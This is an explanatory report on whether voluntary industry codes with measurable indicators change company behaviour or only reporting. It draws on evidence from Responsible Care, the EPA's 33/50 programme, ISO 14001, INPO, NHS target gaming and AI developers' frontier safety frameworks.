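# Do voluntary industry codes with measurable indicators change behaviour or only reporting?

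## Voluntary codes, indicators and how to tell whether a code worked

A voluntary code is a set of rules that companies adopt, alone or through an association, without a law requiring it. The Pacific Institute (2013), a research organisation in California, defines such codes in a draft literature review as commitments "not required by legislation or regulations" that aim to influence or control behaviour. Regulators often have little involvement. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), for example, advises industries on how to write a code but does not approve or enforce one, and only companies that sign up have to follow it. Many codes include measurable indicators that outsiders can use to track progress, such as tonnes of a chemical released or hectares of forest certified. Whether such codes change what companies do, or only what they report, has long been disputed.

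Industries tend to write codes when the public distrusts them. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had an environmental code. Most of the seven represented industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, which sell mainly to other manufacturers. The public tends to judge the companies in such an industry together, so one company's accident damages the reputation of all. Nash suggests that these codes served mainly to deflect regulation, although she saw signs that large customers had begun to enforce them on their trading partners.

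Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, fits that description. The American chemical industry's trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members commit to management practices on pollution, transport and relations with their neighbours. Forest certification puts a label on wood from forests that meet a written standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993 with environmental groups among its members, runs one scheme, and the American forestry industry started a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in 1994.

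Carbon disclosure requires less of a company, which only has to publish its greenhouse gas emissions, often by answering a yearly questionnaire from the non-profit CDP. Under advertising codes, food and alcohol companies promise to keep certain advertisements away from audiences with more than a stated share of children or under-age drinkers. The newest type of code is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which an AI developer describes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results.

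### Process indicators and outcome indicators

An indicator is a measurable quantity or yes/no test used to judge progress under a code. A process indicator covers what a company has set up or done, such as whether a chemical company has a written plan for transport accidents. An outcome indicator covers the result the code exists to achieve, such as the tonnes of toxic chemicals the company releases in a year.

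It can be easy to mistake a documented plan for a change in behaviour. Nash describes an optional review under Responsible Care in which a visiting team confirmed that a company had a documented plan for transport incidents, without evaluating whether the plan worked. The association of chemical distributors had a similar review, which a group of manufacturers considered inadequate. The manufacturers negotiated an additional inspection for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals, in which inspectors reported how workers actually unloaded the trucks.

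Process indicators appeal to companies partly because they are cheap to collect and within a company's control. They are also often the only evidence available. Harrison (2002), in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements from 1997. In 118 of them, companies had no duty to report their monitoring results, and in 47 they had no duty to monitor. An evaluator of such an agreement can count plans and meetings but can say little about pollution.

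Outcome indicators have weaknesses too, because each is a proxy for something wider. Canadian law requires factories to report their toxic releases to a national inventory, and the total weight of on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and her co-author Antweiler weighted each chemical by its toxicity, they found a 9% rise over the same period, because the mix of chemicals had become more toxic.

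### Why improvement among members proves little

Take an invented case. Companies in a code cut their pollution from 100 units to 88 over five years, and their association can truthfully announce a fall of 12%. Over the same years comparable companies outside the code cut theirs from 100 to 80. These outsiders are the comparison group: they serve as an estimate of what the members would have done without the code. The estimated effect is the members' change minus the non-members' change:

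(88 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −12 + 20 = +8

The members ended up with eight points more pollution than the comparison predicts, so the code's estimated effect is an increase in pollution, even though every figure in the association's announcement is correct. Real studies have also produced results like this. The trade magazine Environmental Protection (2008) reported research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides on more than 30,000 firms, in which companies outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants.

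Harrison distinguishes three baselines for judging a code, in order of increasing difficulty. The easiest is the level in an earlier year. A stricter one is what would have happened without the code, given prices, customers and existing laws. The hardest is what a different policy, usually regulation, would have achieved instead. That last comparison matters whenever a government is considering a code as a substitute for a law, but evaluators seldom attempt it.

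Whether a programme appears to have worked can depend heavily on the baseline, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows. It was a government challenge, not an industry code, but companies joined it by choice. In 1991 the agency asked them to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. By 1995 the total had fallen by 55%, and many people, including the agency, called the programme a success.

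Harrison argues that this figure overstates the programme's effect. The agency had measured from 1988, so more than a quarter of the fall came before the programme existed. Companies that never joined accounted for more than another quarter. Measured from 1990, participants cut their discharges by 55% (the same number, by coincidence) and non-participants by 36%, a gap of 19 points. Since participants produced a little under three-fifths of all discharges, their extra cuts equalled about 11% of the 1990 total. Harrison thinks the true effect was smaller still. Two of the 17 chemicals fell under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, and those two made up 27% of the reductions after 1990.

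A similar Canadian scheme, the Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics programme, gave companies even more latitude. It began in 1994, but each facility could choose its own base year after 1987. By the end of 1998 participants claimed a 67% reduction, roughly half of which they had achieved before the programme began.

The remaining difficulty with 33/50 is self-selection. Companies choose whether to join, so members differ from non-members before the code has any effect. A company that already intends to replace a dirty process loses nothing by joining and taking the credit. If many members are like that, comparing them with non-members makes the code look more effective than it is. But companies may also join to deflect public criticism, and if their pollution is unusually hard to cut, the code will look less effective than it is. The eight points in the invented example therefore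 do not prove that the code did harm.

In the 1980s, analysts of energy-saving programmes disagreed about the direction of this bias. Some held that such programmes attract those who can comply most cheaply, which inflates the apparent benefit. Keating, as summarised by Harrison, replied that participants may be the people who would have done least on their own, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. Harrison judges that Keating's point applies best where a programme pays people to make new investments. Where the reward is only recognition, companies that have already borne the cost are the most likely to join, and overstating the benefit is the greater risk. Asking the companies does not settle the matter, because a company that hopes to avoid regulation has a strong incentive to tell officials that it would keep up its efforts without being regulated.

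### Matching, difference-in-differences and instrumental variables

A randomised trial would remove self-selection. If companies were assigned at random to join a code or not, members and non-members would differ only by chance. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, points out that this holds for unobserved characteristics as well as for those in the data. Membership of a trade association is not assigned at random, so researchers use other methods, each of which needs an assumption that they cannot fully test.

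Matching is the most intuitive method. For each member, the researcher finds the most similar company outside the code, such as one of the same size that makes the same product under the same state's rules and polluted as much the year before. The average difference in pollution between members and their matches is the estimate of the code's effect. It is right only if members and their matches do not differ in some other way that affects pollution and is missing from the data. Managers' commitment is an obvious example, since it could lead a company both to join a code and to clean up.

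The invented example uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. Its advantage is that the two groups need not start from the same level. Uckat's World Bank training course, *Non-experimental Methods*, illustrates this with made-up figures for a loan scheme. The profit rate rises from 1.5% to 2.1% among companies with a subsidised loan and from 0.5% to 0.7% among those without one. Comparing the borrowers before and after the loan gives an effect of 0.6 percentage points, while comparing the two groups at the end gives 1.4. Difference-in-differences gives 0.4, because it removes both the initial gap and the general upward trend.

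This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven. It fails if companies tend to join a code just before they close their oldest plants. Uckat adds that the method needs many companies in each group and that a comparison between two, ten or even twenty is not credible. This seriously limits its use in AI, which has few leading developers.

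Both methods also assume that the code does not affect non-members. Some companies outside 33/50 may have cut their releases because they saw the programme as a sign of coming regulation. Harrison considers this possible but thinks other explanations are more likely, given how fast releases were already falling. If some companies did this, the 19-point gap understates the programme's effect.

Researchers who suspect an unobserved difference between members and non-members sometimes use an instrumental variable, which affects whether a company joins but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a trade association sent recruiters to some regions and not others, for reasons unrelated to pollution. In the regions with recruiters, 60% of companies joined, compared with 20% elsewhere, and average pollution ended up two points lower. If recruitment affected pollution only by bringing in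 members, the extra 40% of companies must account for the whole two-point difference. The estimated effect of joining is then 2 ÷ 0.4, or a cut of five points for each company that joined because of the recruiters.

This method assumes that recruitment affects the outcome only through membership. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes it as the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption of the method. His example is a study in which some physicians received a letter encouraging flu vaccination. If the letter also led to other steps that protected patients' health, a comparison based on the letters would overstate the vaccine's effect. Similarly, if recruiters also handed out advice on cleaner equipment, a comparison based on recruitment would overstate the effect of membership.

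Results from political science give reason for caution about instrumental-variable estimates. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, re-ran 70 analyses from 67 published articles. The instrumental-variable estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of the 70, and at least five times as large in 24. This is odd because researchers usually adopt the method because they believe the ordinary estimate is too high. Lal and colleagues mainly blame instruments that barely affect who gets the treatment, combined with breaches of the assumptions. The method divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on who gets the treatment, so when the second effect is small, any error in the first is magnified.

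### Two kinds of decoupling

An estimate of a code's effect does not explain why a code had no effect. Organisation theorists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation has formally adopted and what follows from it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two such gaps that earlier writers had tended to treat as one.

In policy–practice decoupling, the familiar kind, a company adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, a chemical company might sign a code that requires it to inspect its distributors and then never send an inspector. In means–ends decoupling, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, the company carries out the policy but does not get the intended result. For example, inspectors might visit every distributor and check the paperwork, but the number of spills does not change.

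Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more widespread and consequential of the two kinds of decoupling, as pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what their policies prescribe. They expect it where the link between an activity and its purpose is hard to see. Organisations in that position build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main goals. Judging a code therefore requires an outcome indicator as well as a process indicator. A good process indicator, such as a count of inspections by someone outside the company, can show that a policy exists only on paper, but not that the inspections achieve nothing.

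### Gaming

Once an indicator carries consequences, people adjust to it. Gaming means improving the indicator without improving what it stands for, or even while making that worse. In a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated what became known as Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers start to use it for control. The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in the same decade: the more weight a number has in decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

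*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes in detail gaming in the English health service in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers who missed key targets risked losing their jobs. Few voluntary codes put anyone under that much pressure, so the incentives to game them and to improve are probably both weaker, but the same forms of gaming can also arise under voluntary codes.

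Performance crowds at a threshold when a target is a single cut-off, because those below it strain to reach it and those above it can slip back without missing it. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40%, and a year after the target began to count, the worst was close to 70%. But services aimed only to meet the 75%. Some faced strong allegations that they had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which puts more calls within eight minutes' reach but leaves rural patients waiting longer.

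Managers may also hold back so that the next target stays low. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a wise factory director fulfilled the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", a phrase Bevan and Hood take from the economist Alec Nove. Basing targets on each organisation's past results discourages crowding but rewards holding back, while a uniform target has the opposite effect.

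The most damaging effect of an indicator can be the neglect of work it doesn't measure. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Misreporting is cruder than any of these, since it changes the record without changing the conduct. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

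Even so, the targets very probably changed more than just the reporting. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they form a rough comparison group. In March 2003, almost no patient in England had been waiting more than twelve months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. It is harder to say how much of England's lead was real. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey recalled doing so. Bevan and Hood could not separate genuine improvement from gaming, because much of the data came from the organisations being assessed and nobody had audited it systematically.

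## Three views of what measurable codes do

Trade associations, defenders of disclosure and some people working on AI safety think a measurable code changes what companies do. Critics think it mainly changes what companies report, and may also prevent a stricter law. Others think a code can do either, depending on whether it has sanctions, outsiders who can check the figures and a regulator ready to step in. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification.

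### The case that codes change conduct

*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia, sets out the industry's case before criticising it. Advocates of self-regulation say that it is faster, cheaper and more flexible than law. They argue that standards should be more practical and policing better when the people responsible for both know how the plants work, and that a code can require more than the law does. One slogan from supporters was "Don't trust us, track us." The Australian chemical association planned eight codes of practice, on subjects from transport to waste, and made compliance a condition of membership.

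The large chemical companies had a selfish reason to take their code seriously. Explosions are hard to hide, and one executive said the industry had concluded that advertising could not repair its reputation. Even a careful company could not protect its name alone. "We are only as strong as our weakest link," Du Pont's Australian chief executive told an industry conference in 1993. On this account, big companies will press laggards to improve and teach them better practice, because a laggard's accident hurts them too. Regional groups of Australian members met partly to share what they had learned.

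Measurement can also help companies find savings. A factory that has never added up its solvent losses does not know how much it spends on solvent that evaporates. Gunningham notes that companies that act early on the environment often save substantial sums through recycling or better energy efficiency. Defenders of disclosure add that investors, neighbours and staff ask questions about published figures. Their motto, that sunlight is the best of disinfectants, comes from a 1913 remark by Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court. The chemical company Monsanto published yearly reports on its progress towards its environmental commitments, so anyone could see whether it had fallen behind.

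Savings are a weaker argument for codes than they seem, because they count in a code's favour only where the duty to measure led someone to look for them.

For AI, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments the year before, made the fullest case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does. His main example of X is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. For Y, the model must reliably withhold that advice from determined users, and a terrorist group must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who has them can undo the training that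 makes a model refuse.

Karnofsky sees several benefits. People who disagree about whether or when such a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Test designers get a definite question to answer. A company that expects the capability in two years can work out whom it needs to hire by then. And if developers may release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they have a reason to compete on safeguards, which Karnofsky calls a "race to the top".

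Karnofsky's argument about timing is most relevant to the choice between codes and laws. In 2024 nobody had much experience of measuring these capabilities, so legislators would have had little to write into law. He sketched a sequence in which companies experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits follow, and governments then turn whatever has proved workable into regulation. In the same paper he warned that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, because they will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

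By 2026 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he credits the company's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with certain weapons. Blocking those requests took work from many teams with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal gave them a common reason to do it. He thinks this common goal, much more than any fear of having to stop training models, made the policy effective. Karnofsky knows the policy from the inside, but he also advised on it and led its revision, and no one can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

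### The case that codes change reports

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, starts from the same fact as the chemical executives, that the public cannot tell one company from another, but is more pessimistic. All companies benefit from their industry's good reputation, including those that do nothing to maintain it, so many will leave the work to others. The code can still survive, because companies with the most to lose from stricter regulation may carry on without the rest.

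Lenox compares membership to insurance. After an accident, a member can argue in court that it was not negligent because it followed the same practices as its peers. This protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have an accident. If the association admits anyone, poor performers will join for this protection (adverse selection). Once protected, a member has less reason to spend money on prevention (moral hazard). Lenox and his colleague Andrew King found signs of both in Responsible Care, whose members tended to be dirtier than other companies and did not cut their emissions faster.

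An association can do little about such members. American competition law forbids many collective punishments, including boycotts, and fines may raise similar objections. A company that dislikes its punishment can leave. All members carry the same label, so customers and neighbours cannot distinguish the companies that did the work from those that only signed. Lenox doubts that it helps much for a clean company to publish its own detailed figures. Nobody can interpret them without competitors' figures, and activists may target the only company that has published data they can examine.

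The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite put the criticism more harshly. In a passage that Gunningham quotes, he wrote that self-regulation is frequently "an attempt to deceive the public" and sometimes a way to give governments an excuse for doing nothing.

### How a code can forestall a law

Lenox calls the threat of regulation the most obvious reason for an industry to regulate itself. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out the logic in a 2000 paper, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. The public has to spend time and money to campaign for a law. If an industry makes a modest improvement first, the public has less to gain from a law, and a campaign may no longer be worthwhile.

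Suppose a law would cut pollution by 30 units, each unit cut is worth $1 million to the public, and campaigning for the law would cost $20 million. The public would gain a net $10 million, so it campaigns. Now suppose the industry voluntarily cuts 11 units. The law would add only 19 more, worth $19 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of the campaign. The public therefore doesn't campaign, and pollution falls by 11 units instead of 30.

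On these numbers, the code does change conduct. It also leaves the public slightly better off ($11 million against $10 million), because nobody has to pay for the campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which voluntary restraint benefits everyone in this way. They also found that companies reduced their toxic releases more in American states with more members of conservation groups, as one would expect if companies respond to the threat of a law.

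But the good result depends on the 11 units of pollution reduction being real. If the industry can persuade the public by reporting reductions it hasn't made, it avoids the law and the public gets nothing. The calculation also treats the campaigners and the people who live with the pollution as the same group. If the law would have cut pollution by 30 units for a community downwind of a refinery, that community may not care that other people were spared the effort of campaigning.

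Karnofsky's sequence, in which companies test a practice and governments then require it, predicts that voluntary codes lead to regulation rather than pre-empt it. The record in AI so far partly supports both views. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, says that voluntary frameworks helped to inform laws in California and New York and a European Union code of practice, under which developers must write and publish their own frameworks. But the voluntary practice that became law was mainly that of having a policy, and Karnofsky wrote at the time of the announcement that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

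### When the counted task crowds out the rest

A code can fail even if every member is honest and the indicator is accurate. The standard explanation comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time on anything the tests leave out.

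Suppose a chemical plant's safety team has ten working days a month to divide between fixing routine leaks, which the code counts, and maintaining emergency valves, which it does not. On either task, *d* days of work prevent 20*d* − *d*² units of harm, so each extra day prevents a little less than the one before. A team that cares equally about all harm spends five days on each.

The company now pays a bonus that makes a unit of harm from leaks matter four times as much to the team as a unit from faulty valves. The team shifts days to the leaks until an extra day on either problem is worth the same to it. If *c* is the number of days spent on leaks, this happens when 4(20 − 2*c*) = 20 − 2(10 − *c*), which gives *c* = 8.

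| | Days on leaks | Days on valves | Harm prevented: leaks | Harm prevented: valves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Bonus for leaks | 8 | 2 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| Three extra days, all for leaks | 8 | 5 | 96 | 75 | 171 |

With the bonus, the company can report a 28% improvement in its indicator, without falsifying anything, while total protection falls by 12%. The last row shows how the optimists could still be right. If the code persuades the company to pay for three more days and reserve the original five for the valves, total protection rises to 171 units. The effect of a code therefore depends largely on whether its indicator brings in new effort or moves existing effort around.

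Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes offer only a weak reward for the measurable task, or none, when the unmeasured work is important enough. Another remedy is to give the two kinds of task to different people. Karnofsky describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where the framework drew attention to protecting model weights. He worries that this may have led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against other threats.

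### The case that the backing decides

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave an influential account of what determines whether a code changes behaviour or only reporting. They describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator uses persuasion, and most companies never face more than that. Those that do not cooperate face warnings, then fines and prosecution, and finally the loss of their licence. Persuasion works because everyone knows that these penalties can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also want public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, so that companies and officials cannot make private deals that suit them both. Braithwaite's harsh criticism of self-regulation is consistent with this view, because he was attacking codes that lacked such support.

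Gunningham reaches a similar conclusion about Responsible Care. He thinks the scheme was more than public relations, because the multinationals that led it had a real interest in a safer industry. But pressure for short-term profit works against that interest, and smaller companies share it less. He recommends co-regulation, in which government and industry share the task and third parties watch both. The forms of oversight he discusses include independent audits and a right for communities to know what a plant handles. Lenox, who supplies much of the sceptics' case, comes close to this position too, since he blames Responsible Care's failure on the lack of explicit penalties.

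Potoski and Prakash offer a version that relies more on reputation than on punishment. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats a voluntary programme as a club in the economist's sense, which provides a benefit that members share and outsiders cannot have. In a "green club" the benefit is the label's good reputation. It rewards members for work they would not have done alone, as long as joining demands something of them and the label is credible. Strict entry conditions protect the label but keep members away, a dilemma for club managers that Coglianese and Nash describe in *Government Clubs* for programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

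Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, a standard launched by the International Organization for Standardization in 1996. To be certified, a facility has to review its environmental practices, draw up an action plan, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It does not have to show that it obeys the law any better than before. The initial cost ranges from $25,000 to over $100,000. Certification usually involves an outside auditor, who returns every year.

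Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. After adjusting for differences between facilities, they estimated that certification reduced the share of time out of compliance by a little over seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year. The effect was slightly smaller among facilities with perfect earlier records, which makes sense because they had less to improve.

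The raw difference is much smaller. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustment for which facilities choose to join. Part of that adjustment uses a facility's toxic emissions as an instrumental variable, which assumes that emissions affect compliance only by making certification more or less likely. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. They also report that other statistical models give similar results. The assumption could still fail if plants with more emissions have more equipment that can be out of compliance. The timing is also imprecise, because a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years.

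Better compliance does not necessarily mean cleaner air, for the same reason that Potoski and Prakash give in defence of their instrument. They had not yet studied emissions. They suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care, which let members monitor themselves, did not. The managers and regulators they interviewed often said that the audit discouraged shirking. But the ISO study measured legal compliance and the Responsible Care study measured pollution, so comparing them does not isolate the auditor's effect. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if the law behind it were weaker.

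Advocates of strong backing sometimes overlook that a severe penalty gives a company more reason to find that the penalty does not apply, as well as more reason to improve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's earlier framework, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure of this kind, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. A sanction works better if someone other than the company takes the measurement.

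### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Defenders of self-regulation most readily cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has unusually strong backing. After a serious reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO that same year.

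GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the institute (INPO) visited each plant about every 17 months and compared its performance with standards above the legal minimum. INPO had no legal authority and relied on pressure from other utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept its own rules, inspectors and fines.

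According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO could take a complaint to a company's board, and its peer pressure could lead to a change of executives or the shutdown of a plant. Its ratings also affected what a company paid for insurance. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

INPO's members accepted this because they expected to suffer for one another's mistakes. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives that as the reason for their support. The same idea gave the best-known book on the subject, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, its title. The publisher describes the book as an account of self-regulation's "surprising success". INPO does not fit the theory of green clubs very well, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so membership does not show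 that a utility is better than its competitors. Its members cooperate out of something closer to the chemical executives' fear of the weakest link, and also because of inspectors, insurers and a licensing agency.

The people who work with INPO speak highly of it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. The article also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These improvements pay for themselves, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Few chemical companies profit so directly from safety.

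INPO's contribution to the safety record is hard to determine. Every utility joined, so there is no comparison group in the United States. Serious accidents were also rare before 1979, so their absence afterwards is weak evidence, and government regulation changed over the same period.

There have also been failures. In February 2002, a very large hole was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where boric acid had eaten through the steel. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force called the episode preventable and found that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. Sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. The regulator's own indicators also failed to reveal the problem. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing pointed out that the plant had "green" findings for every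 aspect of its performance until the hole was discovered.

Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argues that such cases count against INPO in particular because its standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. He lists outages of more than a year at Davis-Besse and six other plants, and a recovery then still under way at Palo Verde in Arizona, and concludes that INPO "has failed repeatedly". The logic is sound, but a list of failures doesn't show how many declining plants INPO turned round. James Ellis of INPO conceded the general point in slides for a talk at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, calling self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

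INPO's success has also given the regulator reasons to do less. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of team inspection because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. GAO found no evidence by 1991 that the agency was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, but it did find that the public was losing information. The NRC was issuing about 90 safety notices a year, and over two years it had held back about 12 because INPO had already warned the utilities. INPO's warnings are confidential, so engineers at other plants heard about a faulty type of relief valve but the public did not. GAO recommended that the agency publish its notices regardless. In 2026, Camacho reports, Nieh defended a plan to reduce plant inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. This is a mild form of pre-emption by a code that many people believe works.

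The conditions behind INPO are hard to reproduce. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted only 26 utilities on 66 sites, which used similar technology and could not operate without government permission. The oil industry, where reformers hoped to copy the model, has many more companies, and they worry about giving away trade secrets. Even within nuclear power, the model may not survive new entrants. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

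### Where the views make different predictions

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. Do chemical companies in Responsible Care improve more than similar companies outside it? They should if codes change conduct. If poor performers join for cover, they may do worse.
2. Do outside auditors make forest certification work? Those who stress backing expect auditors to matter, but an honest audit of the wrong thing would leave the forest as it was.
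3. Does publishing carbon emissions lower them, and does it make a difference if the law requires publication?
4. What happens to a company that misses its own climate target? Fear of embarrassment cannot motivate anyone if nobody notices a miss.
5. When food and alcohol companies keep to a numerical limit on advertising, do children see less of it? Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests that some advertising will move to wherever nobody is counting.
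6. Have capability thresholds led AI companies to adopt safeguards that they would otherwise have skipped or postponed?
7. Can outsiders check a company's measurement of a dangerous capability? Without such a check, a heavier penalty may only produce more convenient measurements.
8. Do trackers of AI commitments record what companies do, or whether they have published a document?
9. Do AI companies keep to their frameworks more closely once a law stands behind them?

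## Do members improve more than non-members? Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is easier to test than most industry codes. Since 1987, American law has required all but the smallest chemical plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners belong to the trade association. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members on an outcome indicator that does not come from the association.

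### What the code asked for

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, according to industry figures cited by King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The trade association behind Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

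The programme consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products by customers, and relations with neighbours. They set requirements for inputs, such as the functions a company had to perform and the specialists it had to employ, but not for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Each company chose its own target, and King and Lenox point out that saving paper at head office could satisfy the requirement just as removing a toxic solvent could.

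Every year each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. One association publication told members to "move at the pace that's right for them". The official policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 the association had expelled nobody on those grounds. It relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed the laggards to do better.

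The code therefore gave outsiders only process indicators. The outcome indicator came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of how much of each toxic chemical a plant releases in a year. Congress created it in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

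The plants were very different, so King and Lenox first had to make them comparable. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of an accidental spill that a company must report to the government. For arsenic the limit is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. Then, for each narrow branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how emissions depend on a plant's size:

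expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this expected amount, on a standardised scale. For example, a hypothetical plant is expected to emit 50 units, given its size and branch, but emits 65. The next year it emits 60, but the expected figure has fallen to 45 because similar plants have become cleaner. The plant has cut its emissions by 5 units but is still 15 above the expected amount, so its relative position has not improved. For companies with several plants, King and Lenox averaged the plants' scores, giving larger plants more weight.

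Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected for their size and branch, or if they were in a dirtier branch. Larger companies were also more likely to belong, as were those whose names or brands business students recognised. The pattern fits Lenox's argument that poor performers join for cover. King and Lenox also mention a kinder explanation, that poor performers have the most to learn from other members. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. There was no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

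Between 1990 and 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but it was statistically significant.

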